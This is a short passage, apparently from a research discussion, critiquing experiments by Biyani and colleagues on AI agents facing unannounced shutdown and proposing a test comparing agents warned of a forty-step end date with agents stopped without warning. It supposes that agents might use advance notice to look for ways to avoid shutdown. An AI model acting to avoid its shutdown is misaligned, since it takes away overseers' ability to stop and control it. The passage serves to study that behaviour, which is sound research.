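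These experiments also leave out an end date known from the start, the feature that most clearly distinguishes a planned ending. The "scheduled shutdown" in Biyani and colleagues' tests arrived without notice. A better test would tell half the agents at the outset that their session would end after forty steps, and stop the other half at the same point without warning. Advance notice might make agents more willing to stop, since they could plan their work around it, but it might also give them more time to look for a way to avoid the shutdown.
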